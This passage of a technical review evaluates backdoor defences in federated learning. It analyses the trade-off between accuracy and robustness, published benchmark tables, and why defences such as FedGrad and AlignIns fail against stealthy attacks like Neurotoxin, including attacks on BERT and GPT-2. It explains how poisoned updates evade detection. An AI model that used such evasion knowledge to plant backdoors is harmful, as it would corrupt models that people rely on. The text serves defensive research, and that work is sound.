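Repeating an experiment with new random seeds does not show whether the result depends on how clients train. Syros and colleagues varied the clients' learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data, and none of the seven existing defences they tested protected the model in all ten combinations. FLAME did reasonably well in some but failed at low learning rates. An evaluator who has already run five seeds and has time for more runs would probably learn more from a second learning rate than from a sixth seed.

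## What stricter defence costs in accuracy

Suppose ten honest clients each propose a change to one parameter. Nine have similar data and propose 0. The tenth is the only client with examples of a rare class, and it proposes 10 because the model needs a larger value to recognise that class. The mean is 1, so plain averaging moves the model a little towards recognising the rare class. The median is 0, as is the trimmed mean that drops the single highest and lowest values, and Krum also picks 0. Under these three rules the model learns nothing from the tenth client, however long training lasts.

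Now suppose the tenth client is malicious and its backdoor depends on the 10. The server receives the same ten numbers, but this time it should ignore the 10. A rule that uses only the updates must give the same output in both cases, so a rule that ignores this attacker's update also ignores the one from the honest client with rare data.

### Where each kind of rule loses accuracy

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured this loss by training a digit classifier with 20 clients and no attackers. They made some digits much rarer than others, then divided the images among the clients in two ways, IID and non-IID. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

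| | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79 | 98.75 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 |
| Median | 97.72 | 80.36 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 |

The damage is worse than it looks from these figures. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the three rules that did badly on non-IID data had learned only the two or three most common digits. A model like that can reach 80 or 90% only if those digits also dominate the test set. If all ten digits were equally common, it would score 20 to 30%.

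Krum loses accuracy because it discards honest clients' updates. Using one update instead of 20 makes each step noisier, but on IID data this reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The loss was about nine points on non-IID data, where no single client's update can represent all the others. Multi-Krum keeps more updates and so should lose less accuracy.

Medians can ignore large groups as well as lone clients. If six clients propose −1 and five propose 1, the mean is about −0.09 but the median is −1, the same as it would be without the five. Krum and the geometric median also return −1.

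Clipping can slow training and can also change how much influence each client has, and an evaluator should distinguish these effects. If all honest updates have length 2 and the bound is 1, the model moves half as far per round. It will probably reach a similar result with more rounds, but in an experiment with a fixed number of rounds, the delay appears as lower accuracy. If only some clients send long updates, clipping also reduces their influence relative to the rest. In the ten-client example, a bound of 3 cuts the average from 1 to 0.3, and further training does not restore the lost influence.

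Centred clipping, which lost no accuracy in the table, limits how far each update can be from a guess at the average. Karimireddy and colleagues set this limit at 10 or more. Without an attack, a limit too loose to affect any honest update gives the same result as plain averaging, so high accuracy in that setting does not show how much protection the rule gives. The rule did well in their tests with untargeted attacks, but they did not test it against backdoors.

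Noise affects every parameter, including those the main task depends on. If the server adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of $d$ parameters, the noise vector has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and a million parameters, this length is 10. Noise from different rounds partly cancels, but the model cannot fully converge while the server keeps adding more.

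An attacker can also exploit defences' tendency to ignore unusual clients. Karimireddy and colleagues had five of 25 clients copy the updates of one honest client, which no filter can tell from the original. On non-IID data, most of the harm came from the defences, with accuracy at 92.73% under plain averaging but 78.93% under the geometric median, 64.27% under the median and 37.33% under Krum. All four methods stayed above 90% on IID data.

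### A loss that no rule can avoid

A better rule can recover some of this accuracy, but not always all of it. Karimireddy and colleagues proved a lower limit on the error, which Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, restate for training methods that tolerate up to $f$ malicious clients out of $n$. For any such method there are cases in which

$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\hat\theta) \rVert^2 \;\geq\; C\,\frac{f}{n}\,G^2$$

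Here $\hat\theta$ is the final model and $\mathcal{L}_H$ is the average training loss of the honest clients. The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\hat\theta)$ measures how steeply that loss still changes at the final model, and is zero when training has fully converged. $G^2$ limits how much honest clients differ, in that the average squared distance of their gradients from the mean honest gradient is at most $G^2$ for any model. $C$ is a positive constant that does not depend on $f$, $n$ or $G$. The result assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, that malicious clients can send anything, and that gradients change gradually with the parameters.

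Doubling the malicious share doubles the limit, and doubling $G$ quadruples it. More rounds do not lower it, and neither does momentum, which *Learning from History* uses to counter small malicious changes that accumulate. Momentum averages out the random variation in one client's updates, but not the differences between clients' data.

The bound applies to training error and does not constrain ASR, since a backdoored model can fit the honest clients' data perfectly. It also cannot be converted into percentage points of MTA, because test accuracy can stay the same while the training loss changes.

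The ten-client example shows where the limit comes from. Allouah and colleagues call a rule $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any $n - f$ of the updates, the squared distance between the rule's output and their average is at most $\kappa$ times their variance. Here the rule must tolerate one malicious client, so $f = 1$. If that client is the one proposing 10, the nine honest clients all propose 0, their variance is zero, and the rule has to return 0. If the malicious client is instead one of the nine proposing 0, the honest proposals are eight 0s and one 10, with an average of 1.11 and a variance of 9.88. The rule still returns 0 because it receives the same ten updates, so its squared error is 1.23, an eighth of the variance. No rule can therefore have a $\kappa$ below 1/8 here. Allouah and colleagues derive a general limit of $f/(n-2f)$, which is also 1/8 for one malicious client in ten.

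The server also loses accuracy when nobody attacks. If it has to guard against one malicious client, it must return 0 even when all ten clients are honest and the correct average is 1.

How much of the loss is avoidable depends on the aggregation rule. The next table shows $\kappa$ for three shares of malicious clients, calculated with the formulas from Allouah and colleagues. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the trend along each row is more informative than small differences between rows.

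| | 1% malicious | 10% malicious | 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.01 | 0.14 | 1.31 |
| Krum | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.75 |
| Median and geometric median | 1.02 | 1.27 | 3.06 |

The trimmed mean loses little accuracy if the server is set to tolerate only a few attackers. Krum and the medians have a coefficient of about 1 however few attackers there are, and most of that is due to the rule itself.

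Both groups propose repairs that mix updates before the server applies the rule. Allouah and colleagues replace each update with the average of its $n - f$ nearest neighbours, including itself, and prove that this brings Krum and the medians down to the order of the lowest possible value. Karimireddy and colleagues randomly sort the updates into buckets and average each bucket. With buckets of two, accuracy in their non-IID experiment without attackers rose from 80.36% to 95.59% for the median and from 89.90% to 93.27% for Krum. But one malicious update contaminates its whole bucket, so the malicious share can double.

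Neither repair helps the lone client in the example. Pairing gives four averages of 0 and one of 5, and averaging neighbours gives nine values of 0 and one of 1.11. The median is 0 both times. Mixing helps when many honest clients disagree, but one client with unique data still looks like an attacker.

In theory, a model large enough to fit every honest client's data can avoid this limit. The honest gradients all shrink to zero at the same point, and an attacker's update stands out more as training goes on. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the error can then vanish, and they consider this situation typical of modern networks. But their theorem also requires honest gradients to be similar throughout training. With 10% malicious clients and a rule whose own error constant is 1, a typical client's gradient can differ from the average by at most about 41% of the average's length. Gradients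 from clients that hold different classes seem unlikely to be that similar, at least early on. A large model also has more capacity to learn a backdoor, a risk the theorem does not cover.

### Tracing the trade-off

Most defences have a setting that controls strictness, such as the clipping bound, the number of updates the server keeps or the amount of noise. To measure how much accuracy a stricter defence loses, an evaluator can vary only that setting and plot MTA against ASR separately for each attack. The settings should range from one that changes almost nothing to one that clearly reduces accuracy, so that the plot shows where the loss begins. For clipping, the evaluator could record the lengths of honest updates in a run without an attack and try bounds at their 50th, 75th, 90th and 99th percentiles.

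One setting dominates another against a given attack if its MTA is at least as high, its ASR is at least as low, and it is strictly better on at least one of the two. An operator has no reason to use a dominated setting against that attack. The undominated settings show how much MTA the operator must give up to lower ASR.

The same comparison can be made between aggregation rules. In *FedBAP*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network and 100 clients, ten of them malicious. Each cell gives MTA, then ASR, in per cent. They describe the LP attack as more sophisticated than the fixed trigger.

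| | Fixed trigger | LP | A3FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 85.8 / 97.9 | 75.0 / 91.3 | 86.2 / 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 78.8 / 56.1 | 71.3 / 20.5 | 79.4 / 99.7 |
| Krum | 44.0 / 1.3 | 64.4 / 94.0 | 45.1 / 10.4 |
| FLTrust | 77.9 / 88.6 | 67.7 / 29.3 | 78.6 / 100 |
| RobustLR | 79.6 / 70.3 | 65.6 / 3.6 | 78.9 / 97.6 |

FedAvg keeps all of the updates, Multi-Krum several and Krum one, so they form a rough scale of strictness. Against the fixed trigger, moving from FedAvg to Multi-Krum lowers accuracy by seven points and ASR from 97.9% to 56.1%. Moving from Multi-Krum to Krum lowers accuracy by another 35 points and ASR to 1.3%. Against LP, Krum has lower accuracy and higher ASR than FedAvg, so this kind of strictness does not help. Multi-Krum dominates FLTrust in all three columns, but on a different network, the 19-layer VGG-19, FLTrust dominates Multi-Krum against LP. A rule that is dominated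 in one setting may therefore still be worth testing in others.

Being undominated does not make a setting good. Krum is undominated against the fixed trigger, but few operators would accept an accuracy of 44%. (All these accuracies come from runs under attack, so they combine the cost of the defence with damage by the attack.)

The evaluator then has to choose one setting for all attacks, because an operator does not know in advance which attack to expect. The evaluator should make this choice before the final test and use fresh runs for that test. Otherwise the reported result is partly luck. Suppose five settings all have a true ASR of 20%, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of eight points. The lowest of the five measured rates will average about 11%, so an evaluator who reports it will understate the ASR by nearly half.

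Wan and Chen (2021), in *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation*, trained a small neural network to give malicious updates less weight. For each attack they simulated three training runs, using two to train the network and the third for validation. They chose the defence's two main settings by how well it detected attackers. Choosing them by main-task accuracy and attack success rate would be more direct, since a defence can detect most attackers and still let the backdoor through. It would also be safer to keep one attack out of the tuning altogether and use it only in the final test.

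### Clipping, noise and other published sweeps

The best-known sweep, the digit experiment by Sun and colleagues, suggests that a strict defence can protect a model with little loss of accuracy. They tried clipping bounds of 3, 5 and 10. Only the strictest bound, 3, largely stopped the backdoor, and it hardly affected the main task. They present these results only as curves, without exact accuracies.

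Clipping reduced accuracy so little because nearly all honest updates were shorter than the bound of 3, so clipping left them unchanged. The malicious update was averaged with 29 honest ones in each round, so it could move the model by at most 0.1 with a bound of 3 and 0.33 with a bound of 10. The attacker needed a longer update than the bound of 3 allowed.

The noise Sun and colleagues added after clipping at 5 did not hurt overall performance much either. Their text gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise, but their figure labels give it as the standard deviation. A variance of 0.025 would mean a standard deviation of 0.16, about six times as much noise. They offer no method for choosing either the clipping bound or the amount of noise.

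Other tasks had no such gap. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues applied clipping and noise to their attack, the settings that made the backdoor ineffective also greatly reduced main-task accuracy. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, one backdoor in a model of Reddit comments still had an accuracy of 62% after clipping at 10. Adding weak noise brought it to 57%, and the stronger noise of local differential privacy, a method designed to hide individual contributions, brought it to 45%. In another of the paper's experiments, backdoor accuracy was 14% with weak noise and fell only to 10% with local differential privacy, while main-task accuracy fell to 67%. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) tested a defence whose noise supports a formal guarantee, and found that enough noise to stop a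 strong attack in most rounds reduced the model's accuracy by nearly half.

Yan and colleagues more recently tested a range of settings for FedBAP, although this defence works on the clients and leaves the server to average as usual. Each client looks for a small pattern that resembles a possible trigger, then trains the model to label images carrying it correctly. A step size controls how quickly FedBAP strengthens this training when its effect fades. The useful range of step sizes was narrow. With A3FL and 40% malicious clients, the backdoor came back at step sizes below 3, ASR stayed under 5% at 3, and accuracy dropped noticeably at 4.

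The step size also depended on the attack. When Yan and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients, they used a step size of 1.5 against LP and 3 against A3FL, compared with 1 by default. They attribute the increase to the attacks' sophistication, but an operator who does not know the attack cannot make the same adjustment. Using one step size for all three attacks would have been a fairer test and might have shown a larger loss of accuracy or a higher ASR.

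### Screening and perturbation in language models

Stricter defence can also take more computing time. In *How Robust Are Language Models against Backdoors in Federated Learning?*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2025) compared two approaches, perturbation and screening, on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Perturbation changes every update in the same way, by clipping or by clipping and adding noise. Screening excludes suspicious updates, as Multi-Krum does. They also tested FLAME, which combines the two. They used BERT to classify the sentiment of sentences and GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, to predict the next word in Shakespeare. The server drew ten of 100 clients per round, and 10 or 20% of clients were malicious.

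Perturbation mostly failed to stop backdoors. With clipping and 10% malicious clients, backdoors triggered by rare words reached an ASR of 94% in GPT-2 within 12 rounds. Multi-Krum and FLAME kept ASR at 0% against the same attacks. But when the trigger was a whole sentence, ASR rose to about 70% within ten rounds under both defences, slightly above the 68.4% it reached under clipping. Screening seems to have worked only when the malicious updates were distinctive.

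Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off between security and efficiency. Combining the updates took 3.9 seconds with perturbation, 27.03 with screening and 63.20 with FLAME. Kim and colleagues expect the overhead to grow exponentially with larger models, but that seems too pessimistic. The time needed to compare two updates is proportional to their length, so a model ten times as large should take about ten times as long. The number of clients matters more because the server compares every pair, so going from 10 clients to 100 raises the number of comparisons from 45 to 4,950.

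The study uses attack success rate as its key metric and doesn't report main-task accuracy, so it provides no evidence about the cost in accuracy. Multi-Krum discards whole updates, so its advantage over clipping might shrink if the comparison included main-task accuracy. Clients with rare data would presumably matter in language tasks too, for example when only a few people write in a particular dialect.

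### Defences that report no loss or a gain

*Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that estimates how likely each client is to be honest, averages the updates with these probabilities as weights, and repeats the two steps until the result stops changing. Without attackers, it was as accurate as FedAvg on all three image datasets tested. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results under a backdoor attack on the more uneven of the paper's two data divisions, with MTA before ASR, both in per cent.

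| | 20% malicious | 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 92 / 99 | 92 / 100 |
| Median | 91 / 47 | 91 / 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 91 / 98 | 91 / 100 |
| Geometric median | 91 / 15 | 92 / 96 |
| Multi-Krum | 91 / 8 | 91 / 8 |
| Bayesian rule | 91 / 8 | 91 / 8 |

ASR ranges from 8% to 100%, but all the accuracies are within about a point of each other. Even the median, which lost 18 points in the digit experiment by Karimireddy and colleagues, loses almost no accuracy here. The similar accuracies are therefore probably due to the test rather than to any particular rule.

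The likely reason is that the 20 clients were too similar. Karakulev and colleagues split the data with a Dirichlet distribution, using $\alpha = 0.5$ for their non-IID setting and $\alpha = 1$ for the one they call IID. If $\alpha$ is the parameter for each class, a class's share of a client's data has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points in the first setting and 9 in the second, so the "IID" data was also uneven and the two settings hardly differed. With about 2,500 images per client, nearly every class would have been present at many clients, so an aggregation rule could ignore some honest updates without losing a class.

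Multi-Krum also had an advantage that a real server would lack. It kept 16 of 20 updates when four clients were malicious and 12 when eight were, exactly the number of honest clients. If it picked the right ones, it discarded no honest data. The Bayesian rule needs no such number, and matching Multi-Krum without it is a real achievement. (The 8% may simply be what a clean model scores. The attack relabels triggered aeroplanes as ships, which a model could easily confuse anyway, and the figure is the same for both rules and both malicious shares.)

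A strict rule can reduce accuracy even on an easy dataset. On handwritten digits with 40% malicious clients, accuracy stayed at 98 or 99% under most rules, but under the median it fell to 41% in the non-IID setting and 10% in the supposedly IID one. The median's ASR was 3% or less, but a low ASR means little when the model has collapsed.

FedBAP appears to do even better, since it raises accuracy. Against the fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues measured an MTA of 89.98%, compared with 85.77% for FedAvg. They attribute the gain to training that makes the model generalise better. Their tests of FedBAP with some parts removed show where the gain comes from.

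| Version | MTA | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no defence | 85.77 | 97.88 |
| Random pattern, no adaptive strength | 88.61 | 97.92 |
| Fitted pattern, no adaptive strength | 89.50 | 97.28 |
| Random pattern, adaptive strength | 89.15 | 2.25 |
| Complete FedBAP | 89.98 | 1.55 |

The versions without adaptive strength gave no protection against the backdoor, but they still gained 2.8 and 3.7 of the 4.2 points in accuracy. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the additional training on altered images, which FedAvg's clients did not get, rather than from stopping the backdoor.

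The baseline also had plenty of room to improve. Karakulev and colleagues reached 92% on the same dataset with FedAvg and an 18-layer network, although they used fewer clients and trained them for ten passes per round instead of two. A fair comparison would give FedAvg's clients the same amount of extra training, with ordinary image alterations in place of the trigger-like patterns. FedBAP might still be more accurate, and its low ASR is valuable either way. But the published gain does not show that protection against backdoors improves accuracy.

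### When the trade-off is real

The trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable when honest and malicious updates overlap in whatever the rule measures, because no setting can then remove the attacker's influence without also removing some honest influence. If there is a gap between them, as in the digit experiment by Sun and colleagues, a well-chosen setting barely reduces accuracy, and a large loss means that the setting or the rule is poor.

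An evaluator can often tell which case applies from runs without an attacker. A loss on IID data cannot come from excluding clients with rare classes, because IID data has no such clients. The rule is probably discarding too much or slowing training, and a longer run will show whether the model catches up. If the loss appears only on non-IID data, the evaluator should try a rule that treats the updates less crudely. In the experiment by Karimireddy and colleagues, pairing the updates recovered 15 of the 18 points that the median had lost, so most of that loss was avoidable. The evaluator must also check that the new rule's ASR is no higher before judging it better, since plain averaging would have recovered all 18 points.

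Any accuracy loss that remains under the best available rules will probably be concentrated in rare classes or a few clients, so MTA may barely reflect it. An experiment meant to show that a defence does not reduce accuracy should therefore include clients like the tenth one in the example, who hold a class that almost no other client has, and enough test images of that class to measure its accuracy separately.

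## Reading results attack by attack: eight defences on CIFAR-10

Many comparisons leave out detection rates, which help explain why a defence lost accuracy or let an attack through. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reports them alongside MTA and ASR for eight defences and three backdoor attacks. On CIFAR-10, one of the eight defences stopped two attacks but failed completely against the third, where its accuracy was highest.

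### The experiment

All 20 clients take part in each of the 100 rounds, and four of them are malicious. The clients train an 18-layer network on non-IID data (Dirichlet, $\alpha = 0.5$). Each malicious client poisons 30% of its data with a small red square, and the target label is "automobile". Malicious clients make five passes over their data per round, and honest clients make two.

In the centralised attack, every malicious client trains on the whole trigger, while the distributed attack splits the trigger among them. The third attack, Neurotoxin, confines malicious updates to parameters that honest clients have changed little recently, so later training is less likely to overwrite the backdoor.

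The existing defences include FoolsGold, FLAME and FLShield. FedGrad examines the network's last layer to look for malicious clients. AlignIns checks the direction of each update and the signs of its largest values. Snowball clusters the updates and accepts a few of them, and SPMC reweights clients by how consistent they are with one another.

FedSurrogate, Abacha and colleagues' own defence, first finds the five layers on which the clients' updates disagree most in direction, and clusters the clients on those layers alone. The idea is that a backdoor changes only a few layers, so comparing all parameters would dilute its signal. The largest cluster, which must contain more than half of the clients, becomes the trusted group, and the other clients become suspects. The server then scores each client by how its deeper layers relate to the average update, averages this score over rounds, and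 uses the average to remove outliers from the trusted group and readmit some suspects. (The paper describes a high score as a sign of honesty, but its rules treat it as suspicious, as FedGrad does with the same formula.) Finally, the server replaces the five layers of each remaining suspect with those of the most similar trusted client, and includes the result at 30% of the normal weight. An honest client flagged by mistake therefore keeps some influence, whereas FLAME discards the clients it flags.

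The table gives all results in per cent. FoolsGold only reweights clients, so Abacha and colleagues count a client as flagged if its weight is below 0.5.

| | Centralised: MTA / ASR | TPR / FPR | Distributed: MTA / ASR | TPR / FPR | Neurotoxin: MTA / ASR | TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.25 / 99.77 | – | 90.15 / 46.42 | – | 89.74 / 99.53 | – |
| SPMC | 90.18 / 99.51 | 1.0 / 7.2 | 89.67 / 38.93 | 1.0 / 7.2 | 89.30 / 99.76 | 1.0 / 7.2 |
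| FLShield | 90.05 / 99.74 | 12.5 / 9.3 | 89.86 / 28.62 | 12.5 / 5.4 | 89.66 / 99.57 | 12.0 / 6.5 |
| FLAME | 83.24 / 1.91 | 99.8 / 31.9 | 83.19 / 2.12 | 99.8 / 31.9 | 83.48 / 1.33 | 100 / 31.9 |
| Snowball | 69.85 / 5.03 | 100 / 87.6 | 60.52 / 0.42 | 100 / 87.6 | 34.21 / 9.78 | 100 / 87.6 |
| FedGrad | 80.88 / 0.86 | 100 / 71.5 | 82.08 / 0.88 | 100 / 54.2 | 82.26 / 99.93 | 1.0 / 98.0 |
| FoolsGold | 87.34 / 70.43 | 62.0 / 42.1 | 85.55 / 5.71 | 58.0 / 39.9 | 86.13 / 1.48 | 99.3 / 32.5 |
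| AlignIns | 87.79 / 87.76 | 33.5 / 40.3 | 87.75 / 1.03 | 35.0 / 42.2 | 87.23 / 93.23 | 30.5 / 41.9 |
| FedSurrogate | 87.92 / 1.59 | 99.8 / 9.1 | 88.10 / 1.66 | 99.5 / 5.2 | 86.93 / 2.06 | 99.0 / 8.3 |

Detection rates are easier to judge as numbers of clients. If a round has $m$ malicious and $h$ honest clients and the server excludes everyone it flags, the malicious share of the accepted updates is

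$$\frac{m\,(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m\,(1-\mathrm{TPR}) + h\,(1-\mathrm{FPR})}$$

Here $m = 4$ and $h = 16$, which gives these averages per round:

| Defence and attack | Honest clients accepted | Malicious clients accepted | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| SPMC, any attack | 14.8 | 4.0 | 21% |
| FLShield, centralised | 14.5 | 3.5 | 19% |
| AlignIns, centralised | 9.6 | 2.7 | 22% |
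| FLAME, centralised | 10.9 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Snowball, any attack | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| FedGrad, centralised | 4.6 | 0 | 0% |
| FedGrad, Neurotoxin | 0.3 | 4.0 | 93% |

### Defences that hardly intervene

SPMC kept almost all of FedAvg's accuracy but barely reduced the backdoor's success rate. Over the three attacks, its MTA averaged 89.72%, compared with 90.05% for FedAvg, and its ASR averaged 79.40%, compared with 81.91%. It flagged only 1% of malicious clients, so the server averaged nearly the same updates as it would have without a defence. FLShield flagged about one in eight malicious clients, and its MTA averaged 89.86% and its ASR 75.98%.

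These two defences are the most accurate of the eight. Abacha and colleagues write that FedSurrogate has the highest average MTA of all defences on CIFAR-10, but this is true only among those that stop the attacks.

SPMC may not have detected any malicious clients. Over 100 rounds, the server has 400 chances to flag a malicious client and 1,600 to flag an honest one. If it flagged all 20 clients in one round and a single honest client in each of the other 99, TPR would be 4/400, or 1.0%, and FPR would be 115/1,600, or 7.2%, as reported. The same assumption reproduces the FPRs of FLAME and Snowball if they flagged five and 14 honest clients, respectively, in each of the other rounds. No rate in the paper's detection results is below 1.0% on any dataset. The code probably counts every client as flagged in one round, perhaps the first.

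He, Huang and colleagues (2025) present SPMC as a backdoor defence that estimates how much each client contributes to the others. Abacha and colleagues attribute its weakness to differences between honest clients, but SPMC also failed on IID data, where its ASR was above 98% against both the centralised attack and Neurotoxin. Results this close to those with no defence may come from the reimplementation or its settings, so they are weak evidence against SPMC itself, but they do show how well an inactive defence can score on accuracy.

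SPMC's results also roughly indicate how much ASR can vary by chance. Against the distributed attack, its ASR was 7.5 points lower than FedAvg's, although it removed almost no malicious updates. Its reweighting may explain some of that gap, but a difference of this size on this attack is weak evidence of protection.

### Defences that filter heavily

FLAME stopped all three attacks, with an average ASR of 1.79%, but its average MTA was only 83.30%. Its detection rates are consistent with a filter that discards four malicious and five honest clients in nearly every round, keeping 11 of 20, the smallest possible majority. Its FPR is also about 32% on every other dataset in the paper, so this rate probably depends more on how the filter works than on the clients' data.

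Over-filtering, which Abacha and colleagues blame for FLAME's lost accuracy, is probably only part of the explanation. AlignIns flagged about 41% of honest clients, more than FLAME did, and still had an average MTA of 87.59%. It accepted about 12 clients per round, including malicious ones that train mostly on correct data, while FLAME accepted 11. FLAME also clips updates and adds noise. On IID data, where leaving out a few honest clients should matter less, FLAME was 3.6 points less accurate than FedAvg. Running FLAME without the noise would separate the effect of noise from that of over-filtering.

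Snowball accepted only about two honest clients per round, and its average MTA was 54.86%. A clean model with that accuracy and evenly spread errors would give the target label to 5.0% of triggered inputs, so Snowball's average ASR of 5.08% does not indicate a backdoor. Its detection rates are the same for all three attacks, but its MTA ranges from 34.21% to 69.85%. It excluded the malicious clients each time, so the variation must come mainly from chance or from which honest clients it accepted. Abacha and colleagues left out Snowball's second stage because its warm-up did not fit into 100 rounds, so the full method might do better.

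The ASRs of FLAME and FedSurrogate are also close to what clean models would score. The same formula gives 1.9% for FLAME and 1.4% for FedSurrogate, compared with measured averages of 1.79% and 1.77%. The measured averages differ by about two test images in 9,000, so FedSurrogate's lower ASR is no evidence that it protects better than FLAME, though it does have higher accuracy.

### Defences that stop only some attacks

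FoolsGold did best against Neurotoxin, which Abacha and colleagues describe as optimised for stealth. ASR was 1.48% and TPR was 99.3%, compared with 70.43% and 62.0% under the centralised attack.

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) found a similar pattern in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, which introduces AlignIns. With 30% of malicious clients' data poisoned, FoolsGold's ASR was 20.24% for the centralised attack, 42.20% for the distributed attack and 3.77% for Neurotoxin. They explain that Neurotoxin makes malicious clients concentrate their changes on the same parameters, which makes their updates more alike and so easier for FoolsGold to detect. This result is more credible than most in the table because two research groups, using different networks and triggers, found that FoolsGold resists Neurotoxin.

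In Abacha and colleagues' experiment, AlignIns stopped only the distributed attack, where ASR was 1.03%, compared with 87.76% and 93.23% under the other two. Detection does not explain the difference, because AlignIns caught about a third of malicious clients under all three attacks. The distributed attack was much weaker to begin with, so removing some of the updates and clipping the rest may have been enough to stop it. An evaluator who tested only that attack would find AlignIns slightly better than FedSurrogate on ASR and almost equal on accuracy.

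### How FedGrad excluded the honest clients

FedGrad held ASR to 0.86% against the centralised attack and 0.88% against the distributed one, but ASR was 99.93% under Neurotoxin. In that attack, FedGrad flagged 1% of malicious clients and 98% of honest ones, so the malicious clients trained the model almost alone. MTA was 82.26%, higher than the 80.88% under the centralised attack, where FedGrad flagged every malicious client.

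FedGrad's accuracy stayed high under Neurotoxin because the malicious clients were about as useful for the main task as the honest clients they replaced. Under the centralised attack, FedGrad accepted between four and five honest clients per round. Under Neurotoxin, it accepted the four malicious clients and few others. Most of the malicious clients' data was correctly labelled, and they trained on it for more passes than honest clients did. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, however, accepting malicious clients instead of honest ones lowered FedGrad's accuracy to 44.64%, from about 60% under the other two attacks.

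*FedGrad* (Nguyen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that changes in a network's last layer reflect the classes a client trained on. Its two filters rely on the same assumption as FoolsGold, that malicious clients resemble one another more than honest ones do.

The soft filter scores how closely each client's last layer follows the average change, and flags high scores. Its threshold is never above the median score, so it flags about half of the clients or more, however few are malicious. If four of 20 clients are malicious, it flags at least six honest ones. A trust score then clears clients that the filters have rarely flagged before.

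The hard filter starts after some rounds of training and divides the clients into two clusters. It finds the client whose model is closest to its nearest neighbours, much as Krum does, and treats that client's cluster as honest.

Under Neurotoxin, this last step probably went wrong. FedGrad's flagging rates for honest and malicious clients were almost completely reversed, which suggests that it still separated the two groups but labelled the malicious group as the honest one. If it had been unable to tell the groups apart, it would have flagged both at similar rates, as AlignIns did.

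The failed assumption would be that the client with the closest neighbours is honest. If the server correctly estimates that four of 20 clients are malicious, it compares each client with its 14 nearest neighbours. A malicious client has only three accomplices, so at least 11 of those neighbours are honest. Nguyen and colleagues expect these honest neighbours to be far from the malicious client, which would worsen its score. This fails if honest clients are further from one another than from the malicious ones. Neurotoxin could cause that, because it keeps malicious clients from changing the parameters on which honest updates vary most. FoolsGold instead treats clients with close neighbours as suspicious, which is why it does well against the same attack.

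The soft filter must also have missed the malicious clients, because FedGrad excludes any client that either filter flags unless the client's trust score overrides the flag. With the published settings, the trust score can no longer do this once the filters have flagged the client in more than a third of its rounds.

This explanation is tentative. Abacha and colleagues say only that detection signals tuned to conventional backdoors generalise poorly to stealthier ones. FedGrad also failed against Neurotoxin on IID data, where honest clients should be closer together, but it caught every malicious client on Fashion-MNIST with a smaller network. Logging which cluster the server accepted in each round would show whether the explanation is right.

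### The baseline for a loss of accuracy

Abacha and colleagues write that FLAME reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.35 points, but they do not name the baseline, which is FedSurrogate. They measure FedSurrogate's own loss of 2.40 points from FedAvg. A reader who compared the two losses would conclude that FLAME's accuracy is about two points below FedSurrogate's, when it is 4.35 points below.

The next table shows the loss in average MTA relative to three baselines, in percentage points. The 89.20% accuracy of FedAvg without an attack comes from a separate experiment in the same paper.

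| | Average MTA | From FedAvg under attack | From FedAvg without attack | From FedSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 83.30 | 6.75 | 5.90 | 4.35 |
| FedGrad | 81.74 | 8.31 | 7.46 | 5.91 |
| AlignIns | 87.59 | 2.46 | 1.61 | 0.06 |
| FedSurrogate | 87.65 | 2.40 | 1.55 | 0 |

FedAvg was about a percentage point more accurate under the centralised attack than with no attack. The malicious clients' extra training may have helped, or the difference may be chance. The tables give no spread across runs, so a one-point gap between two defences is weak evidence that one is better. The attack-free run covers only FedAvg, so the results don't show how much accuracy each defence loses by itself and how much it loses to the attack.

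An attack-free baseline is still useful when conditions other than the attack change. When Abacha and colleagues increased the number of clients from 20 to 100, FedSurrogate's accuracy fell from 87.92% to 77.44%. FedAvg's accuracy without an attack fell from 89.20% to 79.95%, so most of FedSurrogate's drop came from dividing the same data among more clients. FedSurrogate's ASR stayed between 1.39% and 2.49%.

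### Limits of the comparison

Abacha and colleagues designed one of the eight defences, chose the attacks and set the pass mark. They count a defence as effective if its ASR is below 5% and its MTA is within 5% of FedAvg's. Only FedSurrogate meets both conditions for all three attacks. FLAME fails only on accuracy and would have passed with a limit of eight points, so the conclusion that only one defence works depends on the pass mark.

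They also tuned FedSurrogate's main threshold on CIFAR-10, with the same share of poisoned data as in the comparison, and describe no similar search for the other seven defences. At the threshold they chose, the FPR was 3.7% in the tuning experiment, but it ranges from 5.2% to 9.1% in the main results. Either the conditions differed or the rate varies considerably between runs. Either way, FedSurrogate's FPR is far below FLAME's.

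The distributed attack is a weak test because its ASR was only 46.42% against FedAvg. The suite also has no optimised triggers, rare natural inputs or single-round attacks. Neurotoxin is designed to make backdoors persist after the malicious clients leave, but the clients never leave here, so the experiment does not test this. *Neurotoxin* (2022) claims only that its backdoors last longer than a baseline attack's, and most of its experiments use clipping and weak noise as the defence.

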